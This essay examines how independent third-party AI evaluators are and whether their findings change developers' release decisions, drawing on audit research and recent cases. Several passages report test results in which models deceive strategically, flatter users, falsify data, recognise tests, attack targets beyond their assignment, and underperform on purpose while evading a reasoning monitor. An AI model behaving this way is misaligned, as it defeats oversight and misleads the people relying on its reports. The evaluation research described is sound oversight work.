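A company that selects its own evaluator can pick a lenient one, and evaluators who want the work have a reason to become lenient. Nearly all evaluation that requires access to a company's internal systems is still done by the company itself or by vendors it selected. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) slightly overstates this when it says that AI safety claims rely entirely on such evaluations. UK AISI is a government body, and Gray Swan decided for itself to test every major developer's released models.

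Payment strengthens the effect of selection. An evaluator with one large customer may depend on it for salaries, and knows without being warned that a harsh report could lose it that income. METR has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though they have given it free access to models and computing credits. Evaluators that refuse companies' money need other funding, usually from donors, who may have interests of their own.

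An experiment with factories in India shows how much selection and payment can matter. The state of Gujarat requires certain polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative over two years in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Working with the regulator, they randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system and left the other 240 under the usual one. The new system differed in four ways:

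- Plants no longer chose their auditors, who were allocated at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
- Independent technical staff returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke). Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Plants in that system also cut pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with the heaviest polluters making most of the reductions.

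Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the false reports cannot have come only from a few dishonest firms. The law already required these audits, but the requirement achieved little while the plant still chose and paid the auditor.

The experiment is a limited guide for AI, mainly because it changed several things at once and because smokestack measurements are much easier to repeat than judgements about whether a model has hidden goals. How much each change contributed is unknown, so a company that adopted pooled funding but kept choosing its evaluators might gain very little. Still, a second team could rerun a random fifth of the tests on the same version of the model, or reread a random fifth of the transcripts without knowing what the first team concluded. An evaluator that expected this would have less reason to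 distort its findings, and the second team would need access to only a small part of the material.

Random allocation would be harder to copy because Gujarat had many audit firms that could do the same job, whereas only a few organisations can investigate an AI company's monitoring. An expert on biological weapons cannot take their place. An independent body could still choose among the evaluators qualified for each kind of risk. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators. Companies could pay into such a clearinghouse by a fixed formula, such as a share of their computing spending, so that a bad report would not reduce any evaluator's budget.

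Industry could come to influence the clearinghouse, particularly if the same few experts moved between its board, the evaluators and the companies. A company would also be more nervous about opening its systems to people it had not picked. It could be allowed to object to an evaluator on stated security grounds, as long as an outsider decided whether the objection was reasonable.

### Access next year

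Even an evaluator that receives no money from a company may depend on it for access. If the evaluator's reputation and its staff's expertise come from seeing inside AI companies, losing that access would be a serious loss. That risk may lead evaluators to soften their wording, drop a dispute over a redaction or decide that a borderline problem is minor.

The most direct evidence of this is METR's admission that its need for good relations affected how readily it challenged redactions. This is one organisation's account of its own behaviour, and nobody has measured how common such restraint is. However, Anthropic agreed to host METR in October despite METR's critical review in May, and Apollo criticised OpenAI during their talks over access. Evaluators evidently can speak up, though a company may tolerate criticism of a report more easily than criticism that delays a launch.

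A long fixed term would help keep evaluators independent. If an evaluator had access for three years and the company could end the agreement only for a breach of security or confidentiality, a critical report in the first year would be much less risky for the evaluator. The company would also have to announce any early termination and give its reasons. But an incompetent evaluator would be harder to remove. Long terms also bring evaluators closer to the staff. Financial auditors handle this problem by rotation, so in the United States the partner who leads the audit of a listed company has to hand over the role after five years.

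A company has less power over each evaluator when it uses several at once, because it would be awkward to expel one whose findings the others supported. Someone is also more likely to report a problem. If each of three evaluators has a 30% chance of playing down a serious problem, and they decide independently, the chance that all three will do so is only 2.7%. But if all three are worried about losing access to the same company, they may well all play it down, and the chance could be close to 30%. The benefit therefore depends on choosing evaluators with different funders, backgrounds and relationships with the company. Using more evaluators also takes up more of the staff's time and gives more people access to secrets.

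### Staff, investors and donors

An evaluator may be reluctant to criticise a company that its staff used to work for or hope to join, or that its main donor has invested in. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who writes about technology companies' influence on science, argues that these ties are widespread. He examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations that includes METR and Transluce. He describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and fund charities that fund evaluators, while staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, the head of Guidelight, a forum member, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked for a philanthropy that funds AI safety.

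Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if evaluators had a similar relationship with BP and Shell. He also applies METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. He expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that some former employees have sold theirs. He thinks this misses the point because the public has to judge the whole structure, not each person's intentions.

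He makes a fair point about public trust. His evidence shows that the ties exist, but not that they have changed any finding. He used AI extensively to compile his diagram of them, and invites corrections. The likely direction of any bias is also less clear than in the oil example. A donor who worries about AI catastrophe may want an evaluator to be harsh, even on a company in which the donor holds shares. A donor with a stake in one developer may welcome a tough report on its competitor. The size of any bias is unknown, but someone could test for it by giving evaluators with different ties the same transcripts and company claims, with the company's name removed, and comparing their ratings.

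Staff movement also has benefits. In Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three safety employees dismissed by OpenAI describe their careers. Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo before joining OpenAI, Jasmine Wang led a team at UK AISI between two periods at the company, and Tomek Korbak had worked at Anthropic. People with this experience know which records exist and which questions an engineer would find hard to answer. An evaluator that refused to hire anyone from a frontier developer would lose much of that knowledge.

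As a compromise, cooling-off periods might require a new evaluator to wait a year before assessing a former employer, and to agree not to join a company for a year after assessing it. US law similarly bars an accounting firm, in general, from auditing a listed company if one of the company's top finance executives worked on its audit for that firm during the previous year. The restriction on later employment is probably more valuable, because a prospective job can influence an evaluator during the assessment. However, AI companies pay far more than non-profit evaluation organizations, so some candidates would refuse this restriction. The organizations may have to pay departing staff for the months when they cannot take certain jobs.

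Researchers can more easily sell their shares and disclose their ties. Disclosure helps readers only if it is specific. Readers learn very little from a statement that "some staff previously worked in industry", but they can use the fact that the lead author left the company eight months ago and still holds its shares.

### Who sets the questions

An honest, technically careful evaluator can still produce a misleading picture because someone else chose what it would study. Medical research offers good evidence of this. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues reviewed 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other sponsors. They published the review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), with Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence.

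Industry-sponsored studies were 27% more likely than other studies to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 19% to 37%), and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (19% to 51%). Their conclusions also matched their results less often. Yet they did about as well as the other studies on the standard checks for biased methods, and did better at blinding, which means keeping participants and researchers from knowing who receives which treatment.

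If the methods looked sound, the bias may have entered through choices that checks of the methods do not cover. A manufacturer can compare its drug with a weak dose of a rival, measure the outcome on which it expects to do best, or leave an unfavourable trial unpublished. The comparison does not prove that sponsorship caused the difference, because companies may pay for trials of products that are more likely to work. But it is a reason not to judge an evaluator's independence by its methods alone.

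An AI company could give the public misplaced reassurance without interfering in any test. It might invite evaluators to test a model on short tasks with every safeguard on, when the main danger comes from its own staff using the model for days with fewer safeguards. Each result would be accurate, but the evaluators would not have tested the more dangerous use.

Evaluators can protect themselves by keeping control of part of the agenda. For example, they could agree on half of the questions with the company, so that the answers are usable, and reserve the other half for whatever they consider most worrying. They could also invite suggestions from people outside the company, as Williams and colleagues' argument implies. The drawback is that some of this work will not help with any decision the company is about to make.

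Evaluators could also register their studies in advance. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish clinical trials unless researchers registered them before enrolling patients, which makes it easier to notice if researchers later drop an outcome. An evaluator could likewise record its questions before seeing any results. Publishing the list might reveal secrets about an unreleased model, but the evaluator could deposit it with the company's board or another outside body and release it with the final report. The evaluator should remain free to add questions later.

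### Employees who talk to outsiders

Outside evaluators rely on employees to tell them where to look, so a company can weaken an assessment by making its own staff afraid to talk. This is the most serious issue raised by OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang, which became public on 1 October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked together on the Hugging Face investigation, during which Korbak was METR's contact. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

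OpenAI said the three researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told reporters that the violations were repeated and went beyond work with an outside evaluator, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out", but it has not published the specific reasons.

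The three dispute this, and their accounts differ. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports Korbak as saying that OpenAI told him, orally and without details, that the reason for his firing was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Balesni says he was told that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and denies ever sharing the company's intellectual property.

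Wang's case apparently did not involve METR. The reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. According to the joint letter, she later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

Korbak and colleagues say in the same letter that OpenAI was still developing its policies on such investigations while this one was under way, and that Korbak made every effort to follow them as they stood at the time. Balesni, who was working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable, says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material. All three deny leaking to the press. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

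Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot disclose without revealing the information it wants to protect, and any company that gives outsiders deep access needs staff to follow rules about secrets. But other employees cannot easily learn from a dismissal if they do not know which act led to it. Some would probably avoid evaluators altogether, even if OpenAI had excellent grounds in all three cases. Korbak and colleagues say that people they used to work with have become afraid to speak. Nobody has measured this, and the three have an obvious interest in the claim, though they are well placed to hear about it.

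They feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR or limit outside auditors' access. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations and announced new work with METR in November, so the first fear has not come true. It is less clear whether the second has, because OpenAI now approves a list of the employees Apollo's evaluators may speak to. There is no evidence that the dismissals led to this rule.

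Companies should have written rules that tell employees what they may discuss with an embedded evaluator, what they need to clear first and whom to ask. Korbak and colleagues request something similar. An employee accused of breaking the rules should receive the accusation in writing and be able to appeal to someone outside their management chain, such as a board committee. But lawyers might make the rules much stricter than the informal practice they replace. If every conversation needed approval, evaluators would learn almost nothing from employees, however clear the rules were.

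The law offers only partial protection. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities or to colleagues with the power to investigate. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But private evaluators such as METR are not on the list of protected recipients, so the law might not protect an employee who told METR first. Legislators could add accredited evaluators to the list, at least for information within the scope of an agreed assessment.

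A company's full-time safety researchers cannot be independent of it the way outsiders can, since it pays their salaries and decides their promotions. The company can still let them attach a signed dissent to a risk report and send it to the board without a manager's approval. This would take little time, and directors would learn about disagreements that a single agreed recommendation might hide.

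### Standards and laws

On 18 September 2026, more than 100 researchers and other specialists signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want developers to meet at least five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent of the company and keep full editorial control.
2. Several organisations with different expertise take part and can say where they disagree.
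3. Evaluators can be open about their methods, findings and access, and can speak directly to the board.
4. The company does not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that would survive such findings.
5. Evaluators have access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

The first condition rules out evaluators that AI companies own, govern, or do other significant business with. For example, the consulting firm Accenture announced a multi-year partnership with Anthropic in December 2025, under which about 30,000 of its staff would receive training on Claude. Accenture would have trouble qualifying as an independent evaluator of Anthropic. The condition would exclude many large professional firms that have the staff to do the work but also have AI companies as partners or clients.

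The letter also rules out payment that depends on the findings, but still lets the company pay the evaluator. A flat fee would satisfy the condition even if everyone understood that the company might not hire the evaluator again after a harsh report. The Gujarat results suggest this gap is serious. The fourth condition would help to close it if evaluators had another source of money, but the letter leaves open who would provide it.

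Nobody enforces these conditions. Transluce's *Governance* explains that the organisation founded and chairs the forum, yet Transluce accepted a pilot at OpenAI that falls well short of the fifth condition. That may have been a sensible way to start, and Transluce has been open about the limits. But if the organisation leading the campaign for minimum conditions cannot obtain them, smaller evaluators are unlikely to do better by negotiating alone. Evaluators would have more bargaining power if they agreed to refuse work below a certain standard, though a company could then turn to an evaluator outside the agreement.

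The forum also published a more detailed standard, AEF-1, in December 2025. The letter's signatories cite METR, Transluce and SecureBio as early adopters. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard has large loopholes. By his reading, its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor of the company under assessment, but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. He also criticises its treatment of family ties, and says donors can hold stakes in AI companies without disclosing them.

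Bak-Coleman illustrates this with an invented evaluator who has given his shares in an AI company to his sister, is funded by their father's charity, and receives a lucrative job offer from her during the assessment. Real cases would rarely be so blatant, but if he has read the standard correctly, its failure to cover pending job offers is a significant omission. It would be easy to fix. Evaluators could disclose any approach from a company during an assessment and stop working on the assessment until someone had reviewed the conflict. Bak-Coleman also says that AEF-1 cannot deal with the influence that hopes of future access have on evaluators. This seems right, and is probably true of any standard that applies only to evaluators, because the company controls access.

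The main remedies address different kinds of influence:

| Remedy | Influence it reduces | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An outside body chooses the evaluator | Selection | Few evaluators can do the same work |
| Pooled funding | Payment | Industry may come to influence the pool |
| Repeat checks by a second team | Any pressure to soften findings | Some judgements are hard to repeat |
| Fixed terms of access | Fear of losing access | A poor evaluator is harder to remove |
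| Cooling-off periods | Past and future jobs | They shrink a small pool of experts |
| Several evaluators | Dependence on any one of them | They may share the same funders and fears |
| Evaluators reserve some of the questions | The company's control of the agenda | Some answers may not help a current decision |
| Written rules and appeals for staff | Fear of punishment | The rules may be too strict |

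Laws can impose some of these on companies that would never volunteer. Signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice generally have to bring in qualified independent evaluators for their riskiest models. They are exempt if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if their own search for evaluators finds none. Regulators are also working out who should count as qualified and independent, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about this.

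Legislators in California and Illinois have taken up independent assessment in SB 813 and SB 315, respectively. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let California's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. A developer could have used the certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage caused by the model. This would have given companies a strong reason to seek assessment, but also to choose the most lenient certifier. The attorney general's power over designations would have been the main protection against certifiers lowering their standards to win business, and it would have worked only if the office had enough experts to recognise a lax certificate.

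A liability defence makes the independence of assessors much more important, because a captured assessor could then leave someone harmed by the model without compensation, as well as giving people false reassurance. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

Voluntary national commitments raise the same difficulty. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the independent assessments in the White House accord under a headline about a "giant loophole", and the article raises the question of who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would benefit from a rule requiring accreditation, but the question is still reasonable. Accreditation can establish that an evaluator is competent and has declared its conflicts, but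 Gujarat's experience suggests that somebody also needs to check a sample of the evaluator's work.

### Independent but poorly informed

One objection is that strict conflict-of-interest rules could leave evaluators independent but poorly informed. If the rules drove away most of the people who understand these systems, or led companies to refuse evaluators access, the public might end up with less reliable information than it has now.

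In the worked example of a release decision, a test was worth following only if it caught at least 57% of flawed models. An outsider with poor access might catch 20%, so a clean result wouldn't justify a full release even if the outsider reported every flawed model it caught. An evaluator with good access might catch 80%. But if it doesn't report a third of those, its reports will reveal only 53%, and the company would again do better to ignore a clean result and restrict the model.

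The outsider's failure is easier to notice than the better-informed evaluator's. The developer knows that the outsider had poor access and can discount a clean result. It cannot see what the better-informed evaluator left out, so it may treat the report as though it came from the 80% test and release a model it should have restricted. Company leaders who want to make good decisions therefore have a reason besides public trust to protect evaluators from pressure.

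The objection is strongest against rules that exclude people. A ban on anyone who had ever worked for an AI company or received money from a donor with AI investments would remove much of the field's expertise, and is hard to justify without evidence that such ties distort findings. Most of the other remedies would reduce access little or not at all. An evaluator can see the same logs whether the company or a central pool pays its salaries, and whether its contract lasts four months or three years. Companies that defend choosing and paying their own evaluators on the grounds that evaluators must be well informed have not explained why an outside body could not choose equally well-informed ones.

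## Checking whether findings changed decisions

An evaluator can be independent, well informed and right, and still have no effect on what a company does. The researcher in the invented release meeting could honestly have reported that her 7% figure "informed" the launch, because the group discussed it and wrote it down. Judging whether a finding changed a decision requires knowing what the company would have done without it.

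### Three kinds of use

Scholars commonly distinguish instrumental, conceptual and symbolic uses of research. In instrumental use, a finding changes a particular choice, as when a developer postpones a launch because a model failed a test. In conceptual use, a finding changes how people think about a problem, often without affecting any one decision. In symbolic use, people cite a finding to justify a choice they have already made.

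Carol Weiss, a sociologist who studied how governments use research, argued in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979) that officials seldom act directly on a single study. More often, ideas from many studies spread gradually and change what officials see as a problem. Weiss called this enlightenment, but warned that poor research spreads in the same way. She also described tactical use, in which an organisation points to research in progress as a reason not to act yet.

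Research on evaluation awareness has had this kind of conceptual influence. No single release depended on the early theoretical work, but developers now qualify good test results because of the problem it described. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revised the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to warn that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability and should be read alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

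Citing a finding in support of a plan isn't necessarily symbolic use. Suppose a company plans to release a model, gets a good test result and goes ahead. The test was useful if a bad result would have stopped the release, even though the plan stayed the same. It was symbolic if the company would have gone ahead regardless, but the public announcement could be identical in both cases.

Weiss thought it acceptable to use research as ammunition in an argument, as long as everyone had access to it and nobody distorted it. AI companies usually don't meet the first condition, because the people arguing for a launch can see evidence that outside critics cannot.

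### Tracing a finding

A company or an embedded evaluator can trace a finding by recording five things:

1. **The planned decision,** written down before anyone sees the result.
2. **The result,** with the date on which it reached someone who had the authority to act on it.
3. **The decision taken,** with its date and any changes to safeguards, permissions or customers.
4. **The reasons given at the time,** including evidence that pointed the other way.
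5. **What would probably have happened otherwise,** with the grounds for thinking so.

Suppose that on 1 March a developer plans to let customers run its coding agent unattended from 10 March. On 4 March researchers show the head of product that the agent sometimes overwrites other people's files. On 6 March the company decides to block these overwrites, and it launches on time. Its recorded reasons include the finding and a large customer's request in February for the same block. Without the finding, the company would probably have added the block by its next release in May. The finding therefore brought the safeguard forward by about two months, which is a real effect but a smaller one than making the launch safe.

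A record of the final choice alone may not show that a finding had an effect, so it helps if the people deciding also write down how likely they think each option is, before and after they see the finding. If managers go from about 90% confidence in a launch to 60% and launch anyway, the finding affected them, and one more piece of bad news might have stopped the release.

Nobody can observe what a company would have decided without a particular finding, but it helps to know whether a written rule required the company to act on the result, whether other evidence supported the same conclusion, what the company did with its previous model, and what a competitor did with similar evidence. Accounts from people who opposed the final decision are especially useful, because people who supported it may overstate how open they were to changing their minds.

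Reviewers should not judge a research programme by how often it changes decisions. In the earlier worked example, a weak test was worth running on models with a 3% chance of a hidden flaw, because an alarm would justify restricting a release. It would raise an alarm for only about 11% of models. Over eight releases, there would be a 40% chance that the test changed no decisions, even though it was worth running each time.

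Keeping such records has drawbacks. A court may order a company to hand them over, so its lawyers may prefer vague ones. Managers could also record an unrealistically early launch date and later take credit for a "delay". Giving a board committee a copy of the launch plan when it is made would prevent people from rewriting it later, but it wouldn't stop managers from setting an unrealistic date in the first place.

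### What public documents leave out

Outsiders can usually learn the decision, the official reasons for it and some of the research results, but they seldom learn what the company originally planned or when a result reached the people deciding.

The Astra system card is much more detailed than most, but its account of the safeguards is a public summary of an internal report. That report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leaders' decision that the safeguards were sufficient. There are good reasons to withhold the report, since some of it could help attackers, but outsiders can't see whether the group attached conditions to its recommendation or whether its members disagreed.

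Outside testers may be unable to supply the missing information. Sample contract terms that OpenAI published in November 2025 required testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing, and treated outputs from unreleased models as confidential. A tester who thought the company had ignored a warning might not have been able to say so publicly before the release. Apollo's 2026 agreement gives it more freedom to describe the conditions of its work.

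OpenAI stated in the same account that outside assessments had shaped its deployment decisions, though its best-documented example is a change to a method. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained versions of it to be as dangerous as possible and asked outsiders to review that work. Their comments changed the final procedure, and OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Any company could do the same for advice about a release, and the rejected recommendations would often be more informative than the adopted ones.

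### Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4o

Two decisions from spring 2025 show how easily people can misread a case when they know only the warning and the release.

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot of the model. Apollo's *A Science of Scheming* reports that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. Apollo advised against deploying the snapshot (Fortune, 2025).

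Anthropic released a later version of the model, and there is no public evidence that it ever planned to release the snapshot, so it seems wrong to say either that the company ignored its evaluator or that the evaluator stopped a dangerous release. In its system card, Anthropic attributed much of the bad behaviour to the snapshot's readiness to follow harmful instructions, a fault that its own tests had also found and that it tried to correct with more training. Anthropic would therefore probably have made the repair without Apollo, though Apollo's strong language may have made the work more urgent.

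The larger doubt is whether the fix worked on the behaviour Apollo had found. A critic quoted in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* thought it strange that Anthropic did not hire Apollo again to test the final version. *Notes on Claude 4 system card* argues that a second outside assessment would have been almost as valuable as the first. That seems right, because a warning about an early version is most useful if the people who gave it also check the fix.

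Another of Anthropic's decisions about Opus 4 is easier to trace to a test result. Anthropic released the model under stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, which were meant for models that could substantially help someone with a basic technical background make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 could do this, but its tests had not ruled it out, and it called the safeguards "precautionary and provisional". Its policy at the time required the stricter safeguards when it could not rule out the need for them.

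This looks like instrumental use, but Anthropic had been preparing the safeguards for some time and wanted experience running them, so it might have introduced them soon even if the tests had been more reassuring. The public record also does not show whether the launch waited for the safeguards.

By contrast, some expert testers' concerns did not stop OpenAI from releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger or impulsive plans. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published a week later, describes the decision. The standard evaluations looked good, and users who had tried the new version in a trial seemed to like it. The testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and relied on the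 favourable results. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April and admitted that it had made the wrong call.

The right people received the testers' finding in time, considered it, and set it aside. Part of the problem was that "slightly off" did not specify what harm to expect or what result would justify waiting. The company could still have delayed the update for a few days while somebody wrote a test, with little harm to itself.

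The testers' unease did have an effect later, when OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the measurements looked good. But public complaints and an embarrassing withdrawal prompted that change. Without them, outsiders would probably never have learned of the testers' unease.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, citing the model's hacking ability. There is good reason to think this finding changed the decision. Anthropic gave up public sales that its safety framework would have allowed. In June, it released a later model to everyone with new classifiers, which is consistent with having waited for better safeguards.

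However, OpenAI made a different choice after a similar finding. On 23 April it released GPT-5.5 to the public but reserved the model's most dangerous cyber abilities for vetted users. Transformer judged the two models similarly capable of carrying out a cyberattack, with GPT-5.5 perhaps slightly worse. The release decisions therefore depended on the companies' confidence in their safeguards and their willingness to accept risk, as well as on the capability findings.

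Sam Altman suggested another motive in an interview about Mythos, saying that "fear-based marketing" was an effective way to justify keeping control of AI in a few hands. This is weak evidence, because he runs Anthropic's main competitor and had just made the opposite choice. Scarcity may well have helped Anthropic's reputation, but the decision could still have rested on a real concern. Anthropic's launch plan from before the hacking results would help distinguish between the two explanations, but it isn't public.

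### GPT-6 Astra

The public record is better for Astra because OpenAI announced a worrying result nearly four weeks before the release, so it could not have invented the finding afterwards to explain the launch terms. The dates come from OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and its later announcements.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI concluded | What OpenAI did |
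|---|---|---|
| 6–7 August | It could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity | Paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and monitored all uses of Astra as an agent |
| 28 August | A large training run for future versions could meet the new security requirements | Restarted the run |
| 1 September | Astra had reached the Critical level, but the safeguards were sufficient for release | Announced a release "soon", with tighter limits on advanced cyber work |
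| 3 September | It stood by that assessment | Released Astra, with advanced cyber work limited at first to a small group of testers |

OpenAI acknowledged that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened and tested protections. Its safety framework requires safeguards during development for a model at the Critical level, so the link between the finding and the delay is clear. As with Opus 4, the developer acted before it was sure about the model's abilities. In both cases, the developer had a written policy that set out what the finding required.

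It is much harder to say how long the finding delayed the release. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks because of the Hugging Face break-in, and was tightening security for that reason too. It had not published an earlier launch date to compare with 3 September. Without the August result, Astra might have come out a few weeks sooner, or at about the same time with weaker monitoring.

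OpenAI released Astra even though it had found in testing that the model was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what its written reasoning revealed. In one experiment, researchers told both models to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge without being detected. A monitor reading their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but less than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly.

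OpenAI justified going ahead by pointing out that its alignment tests showed Astra was more likely than Sol to respect safety and security restrictions, and that most of the evidence of evasion came from experiments in which researchers had told the model to evade. OpenAI gave reasons for accepting a known problem, which is better than ignoring it. But its argument depends heavily on alignment tests, which are less reliable if the model recognises them.

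Apollo had three days to test a near-final version of Astra, with access to the model's reasoning for two of them. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned in 50.6% of samples that it might be in a test. Apollo therefore did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. OpenAI published this caveat and released the model. The system card does not show whether the caveat changed anyone's confidence or led to an extra safeguard.

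OpenAI also promised not to accept further loss of monitorability "beyond a limit" unless it found new ways to demonstrate alignment, but it did not say what the limit was. If it published a number, outsiders could check the next system card against it.

### When did UK AISI's results reach OpenAI?

On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with their cyber safeguards disabled, both models compromised the network in every completed run, while Sol never did. When the results were published, GPT-6 Astra had been out for 89 days and GPT-6.2 Astra for 14.

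Those dates do not show when OpenAI saw the results, because testers often share findings privately before they publish. UK AISI did give OpenAI other findings about Astra before its release. In simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out. UK AISI also found that Astra was far better than Sol at solving mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning, but ran out of time for the more realistic tests of whether monitors would catch the model.

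There is no similar public evidence for Zero Energy. In the September system card, OpenAI based its assessment of Astra's cyber capabilities on its own tests and on work by Irregular, a security company. The summary of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the publication date but not the date OpenAI received the results. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, two weeks before AISI's report. OpenAI may have received the results before either release, between the two or after both.

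Even an early Zero Energy result might have made little difference to Astra's release. OpenAI had already put the model at its highest level of cyber risk, so the result could not have raised the rating, but it could have affected how much protection seemed necessary. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a meaningful risk to real systems but no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Zero Energy had stronger defences than UK AISI's earlier network and no deliberately planted way in. Someone who had been reassured by Irregular's result might have wanted stricter limits after seeing the one from Zero Energy.

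The report's most visible effect was on defenders. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience. Tracing only OpenAI's choices would miss this effect. UK AISI could resolve the question about timing, without revealing anything useful to an attacker, by printing both the publication date and the date it gave each result to the developer.

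### How often findings delay a release

Few public cases show a particular finding delaying or stopping the release of a frontier model. Astra is the clearest, though a security incident also contributed to that delay. With Mythos Preview, the finding seems to have changed who got the model, but Anthropic's original plan is unknown. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update only after users complained.

Two other delays had different causes. In July 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI would postpone gpt-oss, which it had planned to release the following week, because it needed more time for safety tests. It released the model on 5 August. Outsiders knew the original plan, which is rare, but OpenAI delayed because it lacked evidence, not because it had a bad result. Anthropic's pause on general releases in November 2026 was a much bigger step, but the reported reason was too general to trace the pause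 to one finding.

There seems to be no documented case of an outside evaluator's finding stopping a frontier release by itself. Outsiders have had more success changing safeguards and documents. OpenAI repaired the jailbreak that UK AISI found in GPT-5.5 and the missing refusals that SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic revised its risk reports after METR's reviews, and companies have extended their internal monitoring since the first embedded assessments. A company can often agree to changes like these without delaying its launch.

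Apollo's list of its own work has 16 entries from August 2024 to July 2026. Each gives the developer, the date and the main findings, but not what the developer did in response. The entry on Claude Opus 4.6, which Apollo declined to assess formally, is dated 5 February 2026, the day Anthropic released the model. Adding the developer's response to each entry would make the list far more useful, though Apollo might need the developers' permission.

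All 16 entries come from published system cards, so the list could not include a model that a company abandoned after a bad result. A finding that led a company to abandon a model early in training would be the strongest example of influence, but the public might never hear of it. The known cases may therefore understate how often research stops a model from being released.

Other kinds of selection make research look more influential than it is. Companies like to publicise findings they acted on, because these stories make them seem careful. Suppose that a company's researchers produce 40 findings in a year, and 10 of them change a decision. If the company publicises eight of those 10 and two of the other 30, then 80% of the findings the public sees will have changed a decision, compared with 25% of all the findings. Journalists and former employees tend to publicise the warnings a company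 ignored, because those make better stories. Combining the two sets of stories would not produce a reliable rate.

A random sample would be much better than examples the company chooses. Each quarter, an embedded evaluator or a board committee could draw 20 findings from the company's internal records and trace each one. It could publish how many changed a release, changed a safeguard, were considered and set aside, or never reached anyone with authority. These counts would not reveal trade secrets. If five of the 20 had changed a decision, the true share could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%, but each quarter's sample would improve the estimate.

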